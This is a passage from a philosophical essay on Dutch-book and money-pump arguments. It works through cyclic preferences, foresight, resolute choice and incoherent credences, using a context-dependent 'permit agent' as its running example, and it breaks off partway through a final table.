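This reply clears Christensen of arguing in a circle, but it gives little reason to accept the additive law to someone who already rejects it. That person can agree that beliefs should fit together in some way but deny that betting odds measure the fit. Appealing to a simple agent doesn't completely remove the problem either. Because such an agent values money linearly, the value of one bet's prize doesn't depend on the prizes of other bets, but it takes a further step to show that the values of the uncertain bets themselves add up. An agent might price each rain bet at 100 dollars and the pair at 300 because together they carry no risk. Christensen can say that a simple agent cares only about money and so attaches no value to certainty. A critic can reply that caution is a way of dealing with risk rather than another thing the agent values. Christensen's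 argument therefore still depends on something like the package principle, although that principle is much more plausible for a simple agent than for someone with a bus to catch.

Maher would give up Dutch books and rely on *representation theorems*. These show that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain conditions, we can represent the agent as maximising expected utility with credences that obey the laws of probability. Maher holds that these credences are the agent's real ones. Christensen thinks this repeats the mistake of defining belief by preference. He proposes instead that an ideally rational agent *ought* to prefer a prize that depends on the more probable of two events, and that the theorem, combined with this rule, supports the laws of probability about as well as his own Dutch-book argument does. He thinks neither argument is close to conclusive. Representation theorems are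 of limited help with an agent whose valuations depend on context, because they assume that rational preferences are consistent, which is the point in dispute.

### Whether the fault lies in the beliefs

Susan Vineberg, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Dutch books, doubts that Christensen has separated beliefs from preferences. Credences sanction bets only in combination with what the agent wants, so the simple agent's losses show at most that its credences and preferences are a bad combination. The same credences might be harmless in someone with other preferences.

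Christensen had considered a version of this objection in 2001, when a referee asked why the argument doesn't show merely that such credences are irrational for a simple agent. He answered that the simple agent's preferences only reveal the fault and are not where it lies. This is more a statement of his view than an argument for it. It would not be enough to add that a simple agent whose credences obey the laws of probability has the same values and no defective odds, so the credences must make the difference. A drinker who does not take the drug is also well, and this does not show that the drug harms everyone.

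A result by the philosopher Lyle Zynda, which Christensen describes, makes Vineberg's suggestion more concrete. Zynda showed that an agent whose credences break the laws of probability can have exactly the same preferences as one whose credences obey them, if the first agent combines credences with utilities by an unusual rule. For example, suppose a woman's credences are always half what they should be, so she has a credence of 0.35 in rain and 0.15 in no rain, but she doubles every credence before deciding what to do. She will make the same choices as someone with credences of 0.7 and 0.3, and no trader can make a book against her.

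Christensen would say that her credences are still defective because of the odds they sanction. A critic could say that her "credence of 0.35" is just an odd way of writing a credence of 0.7. Christensen's account of belief suggests how to decide between them. If she is also as hopeful, worried and surprised about the weather as other people are at 0.7, the critic is probably right. If her feelings and her other beliefs match those of people at 0.35, she has the lower credence, and her beliefs have a fault that doesn't show in her choices because of her doubling rule.

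Vineberg also imagines a simple agent surrounded by "Czech bookies", who always leave her on the winning side. Since she wants only money, her incoherent credences serve her single goal. This is less of a problem for Christensen, who already accepts that an unreasonable belief can benefit the person who holds it, as it does the man who is offered bliss for believing in flying pigs. Christensen needs only the claim that odds which guarantee one side a profit are not fair, and that claim doesn't depend on which side the agent is on.

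*Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* contains a different objection, that the argument refutes itself. Joachim is 60% confident that Sarah is an astrophysicist and a climate activist, but only 30% confident that she is an astrophysicist. His credences favour buying a 100-pound bet on the first claim for 50 pounds and selling a 100-pound bet on the second for 40. If he does both, he loses at least 10 pounds. If his credences are irrational, as the argument concludes, he ought to correct them before he bets, and his corrected credences will not favour making both trades. So if the conclusion is true, it is false that he should bet according to his original credences.

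Christensen could reply that a credence gives a person only *some* reason to accept a bet, which other considerations can defeat. The essay answers with a second example. Someone believes that a car is two years old, which is a reason to pay 5,000 pounds for it, and also that it has done 200,000 miles, which is a reason to sell it for 500. Following each reason in turn would cost 4,500 pounds, yet the two beliefs are not irrational. But this person can keep both beliefs and set a single price that reflects both, because age is only part of what determines a car's price. A credence is supposed to sum up everything the person thinks relevant to a claim, so Joachim has no further step in which to weigh his 60% against his 30%. As long as he keeps both, following them means accepting prices that guarantee a loss. The car example therefore does not show that his credences are rational, although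 the essay is right that a rational person would not simply act on them.

### Books against two people

So far, the credences have all belonged to one person at one time. In "Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs", Christensen asked what a sure loss shows when the credences belong to different people, or to one person at different times. Suppose Ann has seen a weather forecast and her credence in rain is 0.7, while Ben has not seen it and his is 0.5. A trader sells Ann a one-dollar bet on rain for 69 cents and buys the same bet from Ben for 51 cents. If it rains, Ann gains 31 cents and Ben loses 49. If it stays dry, Ann loses 69 cents and Ben gains 51. Together they lose 18 cents either way.

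Neither of them has done anything wrong. Each has a reasonable credence given what he or she knows, and two people are not generally required to have the same credences. The trader's profit shows that their credences differ, but not that they should be the same. So we need an independent reason to think the credences behind a sure loss ought to agree before we treat that loss as a sign of irrationality.

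Christensen criticized the diachronic Dutch book, which philosophers have used to defend rules about how credences should change. Under one such rule, *Reflection*, a person who supposes that she will have a particular credence in a claim tomorrow should have that credence in it today. But someone who expects a drug to make her certain that she can fly should not be certain of it now. She has good reason to disagree with her future self, in the way that Ann disagrees with Ben.

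Another rule, *conditionalization*, is more plausible, and the 1996 paper illustrates it with a dinner. Christensen does not know which restaurant the head of his department has chosen. His credence that it is a Thai restaurant is 0.5, and his credence that he will enjoy the meal if it is Thai is 0.9. Conditionalization requires him to become 0.9 confident of enjoying the meal if all he learns is that they are going to the Thai restaurant. Suppose his own rule is to move only to 0.8. A bookie who knows this can offer him two bets now and a third if he learns that the restaurant is Thai. Each is fair by his credences at the time, and these are his gains and losses in dollars:

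| Bet | Thai, enjoys it | Thai, does not enjoy it | Somewhere else |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bet, made now | +10 | −90 | 0 |
| Second bet, made now | +5 | +5 | −5 |
| Third bet, made later | −20 | +80 | not offered |
| Total | −5 | −5 | −5 |

The third bet relies on a credence of 0.8 that he does not have yet, so one could compare his earlier and later selves to Ann and Ben. Christensen's response depends on his present attitude to the rule. If he already regards 0.8 as the reasonable credence to have on learning that the restaurant is Thai, then this attitude sanctions the third bet now, on condition that they go there. The bookie no longer has to wait, and the conflict is between two things Christensen thinks at the same time.

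A mere disposition to move to 0.8 would not have this result. Whenever Christensen hears that a friend is trying to give up smoking, affection might make him confident that the friend will succeed. Before he hears this, he may see no reason to bet on the friend's success, so he has the disposition without endorsing the belief it would produce. He admits that it is hard to say exactly what kind of endorsement is needed, and that a clash between a credence and a rule may not be inconsistency in quite the same sense as a clash between two credences.

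### One mind or two

The permit agent will pay up to 70 dollars in context A and sell for as little as 50 in context B. These prices may conflict like inconsistent beliefs held by one person, or merely differ like Ann's and Ben's. The first case is a permit whose value depends on whether the season opens, owned by a simple agent, to whom a dollar is always worth the same. If he prices the permit by its expected value, his price can fall from 70 to 50 only if his credence in an open season falls. If he has both credences at once, Christensen's four premises apply to him. If each price list instead changes his credence, the trader profits from him in the same way as from Ann and Ben.

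If the agent knows for certain what the permit provides, his credences are not at fault. Christensen's argument does not cover this case, because Christensen holds the agent's values fixed and looks for the fault in his beliefs. Armendt's account fits the permit agent better, since only the agent's evaluation varies. Armendt locates the irrationality in the inconsistent evaluation itself, a view Christensen explicitly rejects. We can still take from Christensen the distinction between endorsing a future judgment and merely being disposed to make it.

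This distinction suggests a test. The fishing season has not begun, so the permit will be worth as much tomorrow as it is today. While the agent is looking at the first list, we ask it for the permit's fair price today. We then ask, separately, at what price it would agree now to sell the permit tomorrow, when it will be looking at the second list. We could ask the same two questions of a language model whose choices fit different orderings under different prompts.

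If the agent answers 70 and 50, it accepts both prices from a single point of view. A trader could get it to agree now to buy the permit for 69 today and sell it for 51 tomorrow. Since the agent doesn't care about lists, it has put two values on the same thing at the same time, which is as close as valuations can come to contradicting each other. If it answers 70 and 70, it does not now endorse tomorrow's lower price, even if it can predict that it will accept 51 then. Its valuations are then more like those of two people who take turns deciding, each of whom would reject the other's price.

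Even in the second case, the comparison with Ann and Ben only partly excuses the agent. Their credences are both reasonable because one of them has seen a forecast and the other has not, whereas the permit agent has the same information in both contexts. A defender of the agent would have to appeal to a difference in taste. This is easier for values than for beliefs, since one person can love fishing and another can find it dull without either being mistaken. But this defense works only if the agent's interest in fishing changes with the list it is reading. If its interest stays the same, and money matters equally to it throughout, at least one of its prices differs from what the permit is worth to it.

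Two people with separate opinions may also have a practical reason to coordinate. If Ann and Ben share a bank account, they would do well to agree on a betting policy, although neither has a belief that needs correcting. The permit agent is in a similar position because it trades with the same money in contexts A and B. It therefore has a reason to make its prices match, or to stop trading in one of the contexts, even if its two valuations are as independent as the opinions of strangers. Because this reason comes entirely from the prospect of loss, it is only as strong as the chance that the agent will buy under one list and sell under the other.

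## The money-pump argument that exploitable valuations are irrational

Defenders of money-pump arguments think that how much a possible loss matters doesn't depend only on how likely it is. But they developed their argument for cyclic preferences, and not all of it applies to the permit.

### The dean and the three contracts

Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes credited the example in their 1955 paper to Norman Dalkey. In it, a man has three possible jobs. Contract A would make him a full professor at $5,000 a year, contract B an associate professor at $5,500, and contract C an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers A to B and B to C because he cares more about rank than about an extra $500. But he prefers C to A, because the extra $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank.

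*Money-Pump Arguments* retells the story with a corrupt dean. The professor starts with contract A. For 20 dollars, the dean will replace it with C, which the professor prefers. For another 20, he will replace C with B, and for 20 more, he will replace B with A. The professor accepts each time. He now has his original contract and 60 dollars less, and the dean can repeat the offers.

The fees must be small enough that the professor still prefers to make each trade. He must prefer C minus $20 to A, B minus $40 to C minus $20, and A minus $60 to B minus $40. Gustafsson assumes that a rational agent that prefers one thing to another would pay some amount, however small, to get the thing it prefers. Without this assumption, the professor could avoid exploitation by never paying for anything.

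The 1955 paper may not have been meant to show that the professor pays for what he could have kept. Gustafsson suggests that its point may have been a different argument, which doesn't require a dean: the professor would regret choosing any of the three contracts, because he would always prefer another.

Preferences like these need not be a sign of confusion. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, describes several ways they can arise, including one from an example by the philosopher George Schumm. Three boxes each contain a red, a blue and a green Christmas ornament, in slightly different shades. Someone can tell the first box from the second only by the blue ornaments, and she prefers the one in the second box. She can tell the second box from the third only by the green ornaments, and she prefers the one in the third. She can tell the third box from the first only by the red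 ornaments, and she prefers the one in the first. She has a good reason for each preference between two boxes, but the three preferences form a cycle.

### An agent that sees the dean coming

The professor treats each offer as if it were the last, and he could fairly object that he wasn't told about the others. His case therefore doesn't meet Gustafsson's standard, which requires that an otherwise rational agent would pay for what it could have kept for free *even though it knew the whole decision problem in advance*.

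In 1986, the philosopher Frederic Schick objected that someone who foresaw where the offers would lead could stop trading. We can check this by *backward induction*, which means working out what one would choose at the last decision, using that prediction to work out the choice before it, and so on back to the present. Suppose the professor knows that the dean will make the three offers in order and stop at the first refusal.

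If he reached the third offer, he would accept it, because he prefers A less 60 dollars to B less 40. So accepting the second offer would leave him with A less 60, while refusing it would leave him with C less 20. He prefers C less 20, so he would refuse. Accepting the first offer therefore gets him C less 20, which he prefers to A, so he accepts it and then refuses the second. Nobody has exploited him, because he has paid 20 dollars for a contract he likes better than the one he had.

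### Pumps that foresight does not stop

Rabinowicz once agreed that foresight protects people with cyclic preferences, but in 1997 he found a pump that works on them even if they have foresight. The dean only has to repeat any offer the professor refuses, making exactly three offers in total. The professor ends up with A if he makes no swaps, C less 20 if he makes one, B less 40 if he makes two, and A less 60 if he makes three. He prefers each result after the first to the one before it.

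He will therefore accept the last offer regardless of what he did before. He knows this at the second offer, so he will accept that one too, because refusing would only mean making one fewer swap. At the first offer, he can predict that accepting will lead to three swaps and refusing will lead to two. He prefers A less 60 to B less 40, so he accepts. He ends up paying 60 dollars for the contract he started with, as he foresaw at the first offer.

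The economist Ken Binmore identified a weakness in this sort of reasoning in 1987. Backward induction requires the professor to believe that he would choose rationally even after choosing irrationally. But he might think that if he were foolish enough to accept the first offer, he would then behave erratically, refuse the next two and end up with C less 20. If he refuses the first offer, he expects to get B less 40, which he prefers, so he refuses. He predicts erratic behaviour only if he accepts the first offer, which is irrational given that prediction, and it is hard to see why the prediction itself would be irrational.

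Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this problem by changing the offers. In the dean's office, their "Upfront Money Pump" would go like this:

1. The professor can pay 20 dollars to keep contract A, and the dean will make no more offers.
2. If he declines, he can swap A for B at no charge, and again there will be no more offers.
3. If he declines that too, he can swap A for C at no charge.

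If he declines all three offers, he keeps A and pays nothing. But at the third offer he would take C, because he prefers it to A. At the second offer, he is therefore choosing between B and C, and he would take B. At the first, he is therefore choosing between B and A less 20 dollars. He prefers A less 20 dollars, so he pays.

Each choice that backward induction recommends here ends the sequence, so we don't need to ask what the professor would do after a mistake. Suppose he could rationally decline the first offer. He would then reach the second still rational and still trusting himself to be rational. If he could rationally decline that one too, he would reach the third in the same condition and take C. But at the second offer he would know that he would later take C, and he prefers B to C, so he could not rationally decline the second offer. He would therefore take B. At the first offer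 he would know that he would later take B, and he prefers A less 20 to B, so he cannot rationally decline the first offer.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz see no contradiction in supposing that paying is rational, and they say it clearly is rational if he expects to end up with B otherwise. This is their reply to the objection that paying might also be irrational, which would leave him with no rational choice.

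The professor can lose much more than 20 dollars in this way. Suppose an extra cent never changes which of two contracts he prefers. The dean's last offer is to replace A with C for one cent. The offer before that is B for two cents, the one before that is A for three cents, and so on around the cycle. With enough offers, the professor will agree at the start to pay 1,000,000.02 dollars to keep contract A. *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable* (Gustafsson 2024) repeats the argument in one-syllable words and complains that philosophers such as Sergio Tenenbaum and Johann Frick have missed it.

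The philosopher Arif Ahmed has proposed a rule that would stop the upfront pump. Under this rule, the professor should never take an option, if he can avoid it, that may lead to a result he would have rejected in a direct choice among all possible results. He would have rejected A less 20 dollars, because A for free was also possible, so he should decline the first offer. Gustafsson replies that the argument by contradiction still shows that declining is irrational. He also describes a pump that the rule doesn't stop.

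We can adapt that pump to the contracts. The professor has a free ticket in a draw that gives him A, B or C with equal chances. He can pay 20 dollars now to receive whatever he draws with no further offers. If he declines, then after the draw the dean will offer, for 40 dollars, to replace his contract with the one he prefers to it. He would accept the offer whichever contract he drew, so declining gives him an equal chance of each contract, less 40 dollars. Paying now gives him the same chances less 20 dollars, which is better. He would have chosen the free draw over either result, so Ahmed's rule can't require him to avoid both, and he pays the 20 dollars.

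### From the payment to irrationality

The professor's payment proves that his preferences are irrational only given further principles, which *Money-Pump Arguments* lists. One is that what it is rational to choose at any point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. Defenders of *resolute choice* reject this principle and would say the professor should keep contract A by sticking to a plan to decline every offer. Another is that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something one could have kept for free by declining every offer. Gustafsson does not extend this principle to every series of choices that turns out worse than some alternative, because even clearly rational preferences can lead to such a series when there are infinitely many offers.

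The last principle is that if preferences would force an agent to be irrational in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation. Gustafsson's reason is that rationality should not depend on luck. A professor with cyclic preferences and an honest dean is no more rational than one with the same preferences whose dean takes bribes. So an imaginary money pump can count against real preferences, as long as the situation is possible.

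One could defend the professor by saying that contract A was never available for free. At the first offer, he can't make his later self decline B, so the best he can secure is A less 20 dollars. Gustafsson agrees that paying is reasonable given the professor's preferences, but says the argument is directed at the preferences. His cyclic preferences prevent him from securing A. This reply works well because the professor has the same preferences at every offer, so he can't blame a later self who wants something else.

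### The permit with foresight

The permit agent, whose fair price is 70 dollars under the first list and 50 under the second, lost 18 dollars by buying the permit for 69 and selling it for 51. Suppose it knows in advance that the trader will show it the second list tomorrow and offer 51. It can predict that it will sell, so buying today would leave it 18 dollars poorer and without a permit. It therefore declines to buy, so its foresight prevents the money pump.

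Suppose instead that the agent already owns the permit when it sees the first list. It still expects to sell the permit for 51 dollars tomorrow, but today it values the permit at 70. By today's valuation, that sale will cost it 19 dollars, so it will pay up to 19 dollars not to see the second list. If the trader charges 18, the agent pays and keeps the permit. It could have kept both the permit and the 18 dollars by declining both offers.

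The agent with foresight has lost exactly as much as the one without it. In general, suppose the trader leaves the agent a margin of e on each offer. He will offer v(B) + e for the permit and charge v(A) − v(B) − 2e for not making that offer. This charge equals his profit from the round trip.

The trader can also make money through ordinary sales. The philosopher Tom Dougherty designed a pump that starts with the agent already holding one unit of each good in the cycle. Applied to the permit, his design has the agent start with one permit and value a second as much as the first. Under the first list, the trader offers to sell the agent a second permit for 69 dollars. Tomorrow, under the second list, he will offer to buy one permit for 51 dollars.

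Buying the second permit makes the agent one dollar better off by its present valuation, whether or not it sells one tomorrow. So it buys one for 69 dollars, sells one for 51, and ends up with one permit, as before, but 18 dollars less. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz point out that Dougherty's approach works only for goods that come in units, and only if the agent values each extra unit as much as the last. It also assumes that today's choice won't affect tomorrow's.

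With more offers, the loss can exceed the 20-dollar difference between the agent's two prices. In the following sequence, the trader alternates between the lists, and accepting any offer ends the sequence. The agent knows all this from the start. The last two columns give the dollar value of each choice under the list the agent is looking at, given what it expects to do later.

| Offer | List | What the trader offers | Value of accepting | Value of refusing |
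|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | Keep the permit for a fee of 54 | 16 | 15 |
| 2 | Second | Sell the permit for 15 | 15 | 14 |
| 3 | First | Keep the permit for a fee of 36 | 34 | 33 |
| 4 | Second | Sell the permit for 33 | 33 | 32 |
| 5 | First | Keep the permit for a fee of 18 | 52 | 51 |
| 6 | Second | Sell the permit for 51 | 51 | 50 |

The table is easiest to follow from the bottom. At offer 6, the agent would sell. At offer 5, it would pay 18 dollars to prevent that sale. At offer 4, it values the permit at only 50 dollars, and refusing would lead to the 18-dollar fee, so it would rather sell for 33. Continuing upwards to the first offer, we find that the agent accepts it and pays 54 dollars to keep a permit that it could have kept for nothing by refusing all six offers. This sequence parallels the one that cost the professor a million dollars. Neither requires the agent to predict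 what it would do after an irrational choice.

### Whether the owner's payment proves a fault

*Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson 2026) describes a payment much like the permit owner's. One urn contains equal numbers of red and black balls, and a second contains red and black balls in unknown proportions. Someone will draw a ball from each. An agent that dislikes ambiguous evidence would rather have a ticket that pays $100 if the ball from the first urn is red than a similar ticket for the second urn.

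Suppose the agent will first learn whether the two balls match. If they do, the tickets pay in the same cases. If they don't, the ticket for the unknown urn pays whenever the ball from the known urn is black, which is as likely as red as far as the agent knows. Either way, the agent will stop preferring the ticket for the known urn, and will switch if keeping it requires even a tiny fee. But before learning whether the balls match, it would rather pay a slightly larger fee to keep that ticket than face the later choice. Elga and Gustafsson prove, on modest assumptions about learning, that any agent with this attitude to ambiguity faces some reversal of this kind.

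The proof assumes that the agent's preferences over outcomes never change, so the reversal comes from how it handles evidence. The permit owner learns nothing from the second list, and its preference reverses because the permit becomes worth less to it. The proof's assumption rules out such a change. But the last step of the argument, from a foreseen reversal to a payment, applies to the permit owner too.

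Elga and Gustafsson add that the payment would count against an agent only if agents with suitable preferences could avoid it. Such agents can avoid it in the permit case, because an agent with the same price under both lists never expects to accept an offer tomorrow that it would reject today, so it has no reason to pay.

The owner's payment is also a loss by both of its valuations. Under the first list, the permit is worth 70 dollars to the owner without the fee and 52 after it pays 18. Under the second, these values are 50 and 32. But it is unclear whether the owner could really have kept the permit for free. If it made both days' decisions together, it could decline both offers. Rabinowicz (2006), in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments*, observes that a logically competent agent is exploitable only if it decides matters one by one. The owner does this, and tomorrow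 it will decide by a different valuation.

Two people could make the same payments. Suppose Ann and Ben own a permit together and take turns deciding what to do with it. Ann values it at 70 dollars and Ben at 50. Ann will pay the trader 18 dollars not to ask Ben, and in the longer sequence she will pay 54. Both would have preferred to keep the permit for free, yet neither has made a mistake. The philosopher Brian Hedden similarly defends money-pumped agents by comparing them to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where two rational players each do what is best for themselves whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

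Gustafsson replies that the players get into trouble because they want different things, whereas someone with cyclic preferences wants the same things throughout. This is a good answer in the professor's case, but it does not apply to the owner, who prefers the permit to 51 dollars today and will prefer the 51 dollars tomorrow.

The owner may think that tomorrow's valuation will be a mistake, perhaps because cheap permits on a list make any permit look less valuable than it is. Paying to avoid the list is then a sensible precaution. Rabinowicz uses a similar case to argue that exploitability doesn't prove irrationality. Someone who expects to be brainwashed into doubting a well-supported claim has good reason to violate Reflection. A bookie who makes her the right offers over time can take her money, but her present belief is still reasonable. The same is true of the person who expects a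 drug to convince her that she can fly.

Similarly, the owner's payment does not show anything wrong with its present price of 70. If tomorrow's price is a mistake, as the owner believes, then the fault in its valuations is that mistake, which the owner knew about before the trader asked for money.

If the owner instead agrees today that 50 will be the right price tomorrow, it has no reason to pay, since it thinks selling at 51 is a good deal. This is the agent that answered 70 and 50 to the pair of questions suggested by Christensen's distinction. It puts two prices on the same thing at the same time, and we can object to that without a money-pump argument.

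The remaining case is an owner who regards neither price as mistaken and simply wants the permit more on some days than on others. This owner pays to avoid the second list, as Ann pays to keep the decision from Ben. The argument shows that the owner is irrational only if Gustafsson's last principle applies to the rule that determines the owner's preferences under each list, as well as to the preferences the owner has at any one time. There is some reason to extend the principle to the rule, because the owner follows the same rule throughout, whereas Ann and Ben have no rule in common. But anyone who thinks an agent may want different things at different times will reject this extension, which the cyclic pump doesn't need.

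## The view that exploitability is a hazard and not a fault of reason

Many critics of Dutch-book and money-pump arguments accept that the right trader could take money from an agent with inconsistent valuations, but deny that this shows anything wrong with the valuations. On their view, the agent is like someone who cannot swim, who is in danger near deep water but has not made a mistake in reasoning. Their case is strongest if the agent can avoid the loss while keeping its valuations, and philosophers have proposed several ways for it to do so.

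### Three trades and their sum

The agent finds each bet in a Dutch book acceptable on its own. It follows that she finds them acceptable together only if we assume the package principle, on which their values add up. Armendt traces criticism of this assumption to the philosopher Henry Kyburg in 1978 and to Schick's "Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps" in 1986. Schick's objection also covers trades. A person may think each of three trades worth making without thinking all three worth making together, and once she sees what she has already agreed to, she can refuse the last.

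The package principle fails badly for the professor with cyclic preferences. Suppose he would pay up to $100 for any one of the dean's three swaps, and the dean charges $20 for each.

| Swap | Gain when judged alone | Sum of the gains so far | What he then has |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for C | 80 | 80 | Contract C, less 20 |
| C for B | 80 | 160 | Contract B, less 40 |
| B for A | 80 | 240 | Contract A, less 60 |

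The package principle implies that the three swaps together are worth 240 dollars to him, but they give him back his original contract and cost him 60 dollars. If he looks at all three together when the dean makes the last offer, he can see this and refuse.

However, refusing then leaves him with contract B and 40 dollars less. He likes that less than A with 60 dollars less, and much less than the A he started with. He has stopped the dean from repeating the cycle, but he would have done better to stop after the first swap, with C and 20 dollars less. Schick's objection also doesn't affect the upfront pump, in which the professor pays 20 dollars at the start to keep A, because at each offer he compares complete results rather than adding up the values of separate trades.

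The package principle matters more in Dutch books. Weatherson (2005), in *Dutch Books and Infinity*, compares bets to strawberries and cream, which someone may value highly together but hardly at all apart. Christensen tried to exclude such effects by using a simple agent, who values each dollar as much as the last. Weatherson replies that the most interesting opponents of the probability laws think bets can complement each other even for a simple agent. These opponents use Dempster-Shafer theory, in which one's degrees of belief in a claim and its negation may add up to less than 1 when there is little evidence either way.

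An agent that will sell a bet on rain for 0.3 and a bet on no rain for 0.6 can avoid a sure loss if it remembers the first sale. The two bets together must pay out 1, so after selling the bet on rain for 0.3, the agent can ask at least 0.7 for the bet on no rain. One could answer that prices add up even if values don't, so the agent has in effect offered the pair for 0.9. This answer assumes that the second price stays the same after the first sale.

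In *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, Rabinowicz (2014) concludes from cases like these that Dutch books and money pumps support only the conditional advice that an agent should have consistent beliefs and preferences if it is going to decide matters one by one. This is perhaps the most careful version of the view that exploitability is a hazard. Even on this version the hazard is not small, because considering every combination of options takes effort, and a person may be unable to commit herself now to what she will do next year. Rabinowicz finds the arguments about trades over time more compelling than those about bets placed at once, because deciding matters together is much harder when they are spread over time.

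### Plans and records

The philosopher Edward McClennen argued that an agent can unify its decisions over time by *resolute choice*, carrying out a plan it adopted earlier even when its present preferences favour abandoning the plan. As Rabinowicz reads him, McClennen thinks the later self should comply because the plan is a reasonable compromise that benefits both the earlier and later selves, not merely because the earlier self adopted it.

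Without a plan, the permit owner pays 18 dollars today to stop the trader from offering 51 for the permit tomorrow. If it plans to refuse both deals and does so, it keeps the permit and the 18 dollars, which is better by both of its valuations. To carry out the plan, it has to turn down 51 dollars for a permit it values at 50 at the time, so it gives up one dollar by that valuation, but the plan as a whole saves it 18.

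An agent can also protect itself without a plan, by keeping a record of what it started with. It rejects any trade that would leave it with something worse, by every one of its valuations, than it would have had by refusing all offers. No series of trades can then leave it worse off by all its valuations.

If this agent starts with 100 dollars and buys the permit for 69 under the first list, it will refuse to sell for 51 under the second, since it would then have 82 dollars and no permit. In the sequence of six offers that cost the permit owner 54 dollars, it refuses the first five and sells at the sixth for 51, which is a gain by its valuation under the second list. The rule does even better for the professor in the upfront pump. He refuses to pay for A, refuses to swap A for B, and then takes C, which he prefers to the A he started with, at no charge.

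Following the rule sometimes means choosing against a present preference. The permit agent that refuses 51 dollars is left with 31 dollars and a permit it values at 50, a total of 81, when accepting would have left it with 82. The professor turns down B in the second offer and gets C, although he prefers B.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson asks what a resolute agent prefers when the tempting offer arrives. If it still prefers to accept, refusing is irrational, because its preferences already reflect everything it cares about. If the plan has changed its preferences, it has escaped by giving up the preferences the argument was directed against. In that case, he writes, "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". For the same reason, he isn't troubled by evidence that people avoid being pumped for money repeatedly.

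Perhaps the agent has committed itself in advance to a course of action, as Odysseus did when he had his crew bind him to the mast. Gustafsson replies that this adds an option the original problem did not contain. One can also imagine a version in which the drawbacks of committing outweigh the benefits.

The agent might instead care about keeping to its plan or about not being exploited, but Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about either for its own sake. By the time the professor faces the last offer, his reasons for adopting the plan are no longer relevant to his choice, and if he has already lost the chance to keep A for free, that loss is a sunk cost.

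The economist Mark Machina gives an example in which the past does seem to matter. A mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin, tosses a coin to decide who gets it, and Abigail wins. Before the toss the mother was indifferent about which child got the treat, but now she prefers to give it to Abigail. Gustafsson answers that the mother cares about fairness, so giving Abigail the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from simply choosing her. A similar difference is hard to find for the permit agent, which does not care whether it bought the permit it sells or received it as a gift.

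This reply is persuasive about the professor, who has only one set of preferences and must sometimes act against it. The permit owner has a slightly better defence, because refusing 51 dollars is one dollar worse by its second valuation but 19 dollars better by its first. Gustafsson could respond that the owner no longer holds the first valuation when it sees the second list, whereas McClennen's idea of a compromise between selves assumes that the first valuation still has some weight.

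The two sides are also partly answering different questions. Ahmed's rule requires the professor to turn down the upfront payment, and he points out that someone who follows it avoids exploitation even if his preferences are irrational. Gustafsson calls this irrelevant because he is asking whether cyclic preferences are rational, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether an agent with such preferences will lose money.

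### Credences that do not lead to the bets

In "Incoherence without Exploitability" (2013), Hedden questions whether inconsistent credences would lead an agent to accept the bets in a Dutch book. The Dutch-book argument relies on Ramsey's betting rule, that someone with credence c in a claim should pay up to c × S for a bet that pays S if the claim is true. Hedden thinks the agent should maximise expected utility instead, even if its credences break the laws of probability.

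The two rules give the same advice to an agent whose credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1. Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, shows how they come apart for Cináed, who has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and 0.2 that it won't. Someone offers Cináed £65 for a bet that would oblige him to pay £100 if it rains. By Ramsey's rule, the bet is worth £60, so he should sell it. But his expected utility from selling is

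0.6 × (65 − 100) + 0.2 × 65 = −21 + 13 = −8,

and his expected utility from refusing is 0, so Hedden would have him refuse.

In general, an agent with credence c in a claim and d in its negation expects c(S − x) − dx from paying x for a bet that returns S if the claim is true. This is positive if x is less than S × c/(c + d). Cináed's fair prices are therefore £75 for a £100 bet on rain and £25 for a £100 bet on no rain, which add up to £100, so nobody can make a book against him with those two bets. The agent whose credences in rain and no rain are 0.3 and 0.6 would set prices of 1/3 and 2/3. It would therefore refuse to sell the bets for 0.3 and 0.6, but the trader needs it to sell at those prices.

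On this view, the sure loss in a Dutch book comes from a bad betting rule. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* gives an analogy. Suppose that whenever someone falls in love, he spends a week eating nothing but mud and leaves, which make him ill. His response to being in love is irrational, but this doesn't show that falling in love was irrational.

Pettigrew's first response to Hedden is to allow an agent with inconsistent credences to follow either rule. Ramsey's rule would then permit the agent to accept the losing bets, and Pettigrew thinks that credences are irrational if they even *permit* a series of choices that is certain to turn out worse than another. His second response is that Hedden's rule can give conflicting instructions. Suppose Cináed has to choose between two bets, and his credences about rain don't match his credences about combinations of rain and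 wind. If he uses one set of credences, the first bet has an expected utility of 2 and the second 0, but if he uses the other set, these values are reversed. Pettigrew takes this as a reason to treat the rule as a permission rather than a requirement. Hedden takes it to show that the credences are irrational, so he is not defending inconsistency in general.

It is less clear that Ramsey's rule is even permissible. Pettigrew considers an agent with a credence of 0.99 in both a claim and its negation. By Ramsey's rule, this agent should pay £98 for a £100 bet on the claim, risking £98 to gain £2 even though it is equally confident of winning and losing. By Hedden's rule, it should pay at most £50, which Pettigrew agrees is more sensible.

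The other response, in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, accepts Hedden's rule and looks for bad choices other than Dutch books. We can illustrate it with a race that one of three boats, X, Y and Z, must win. An agent has a credence of 0.7 that X will win and 0 that Y or Z will, but a credence of 0.8 that X or Y will win and 0 that Z will. With Hedden's rule, it bets as if X were certain to win, so these credences do not lead it into a Dutch book. Now it has to choose between two options with these payoffs:

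| Option | X wins | Y wins | Z wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 78 | 77 | 77 | 0.7 × 78 + 0 × 77 = 54.6 |
| Second | 74 | 74 | 75 | 0.8 × 74 + 0 × 75 = 59.2 |

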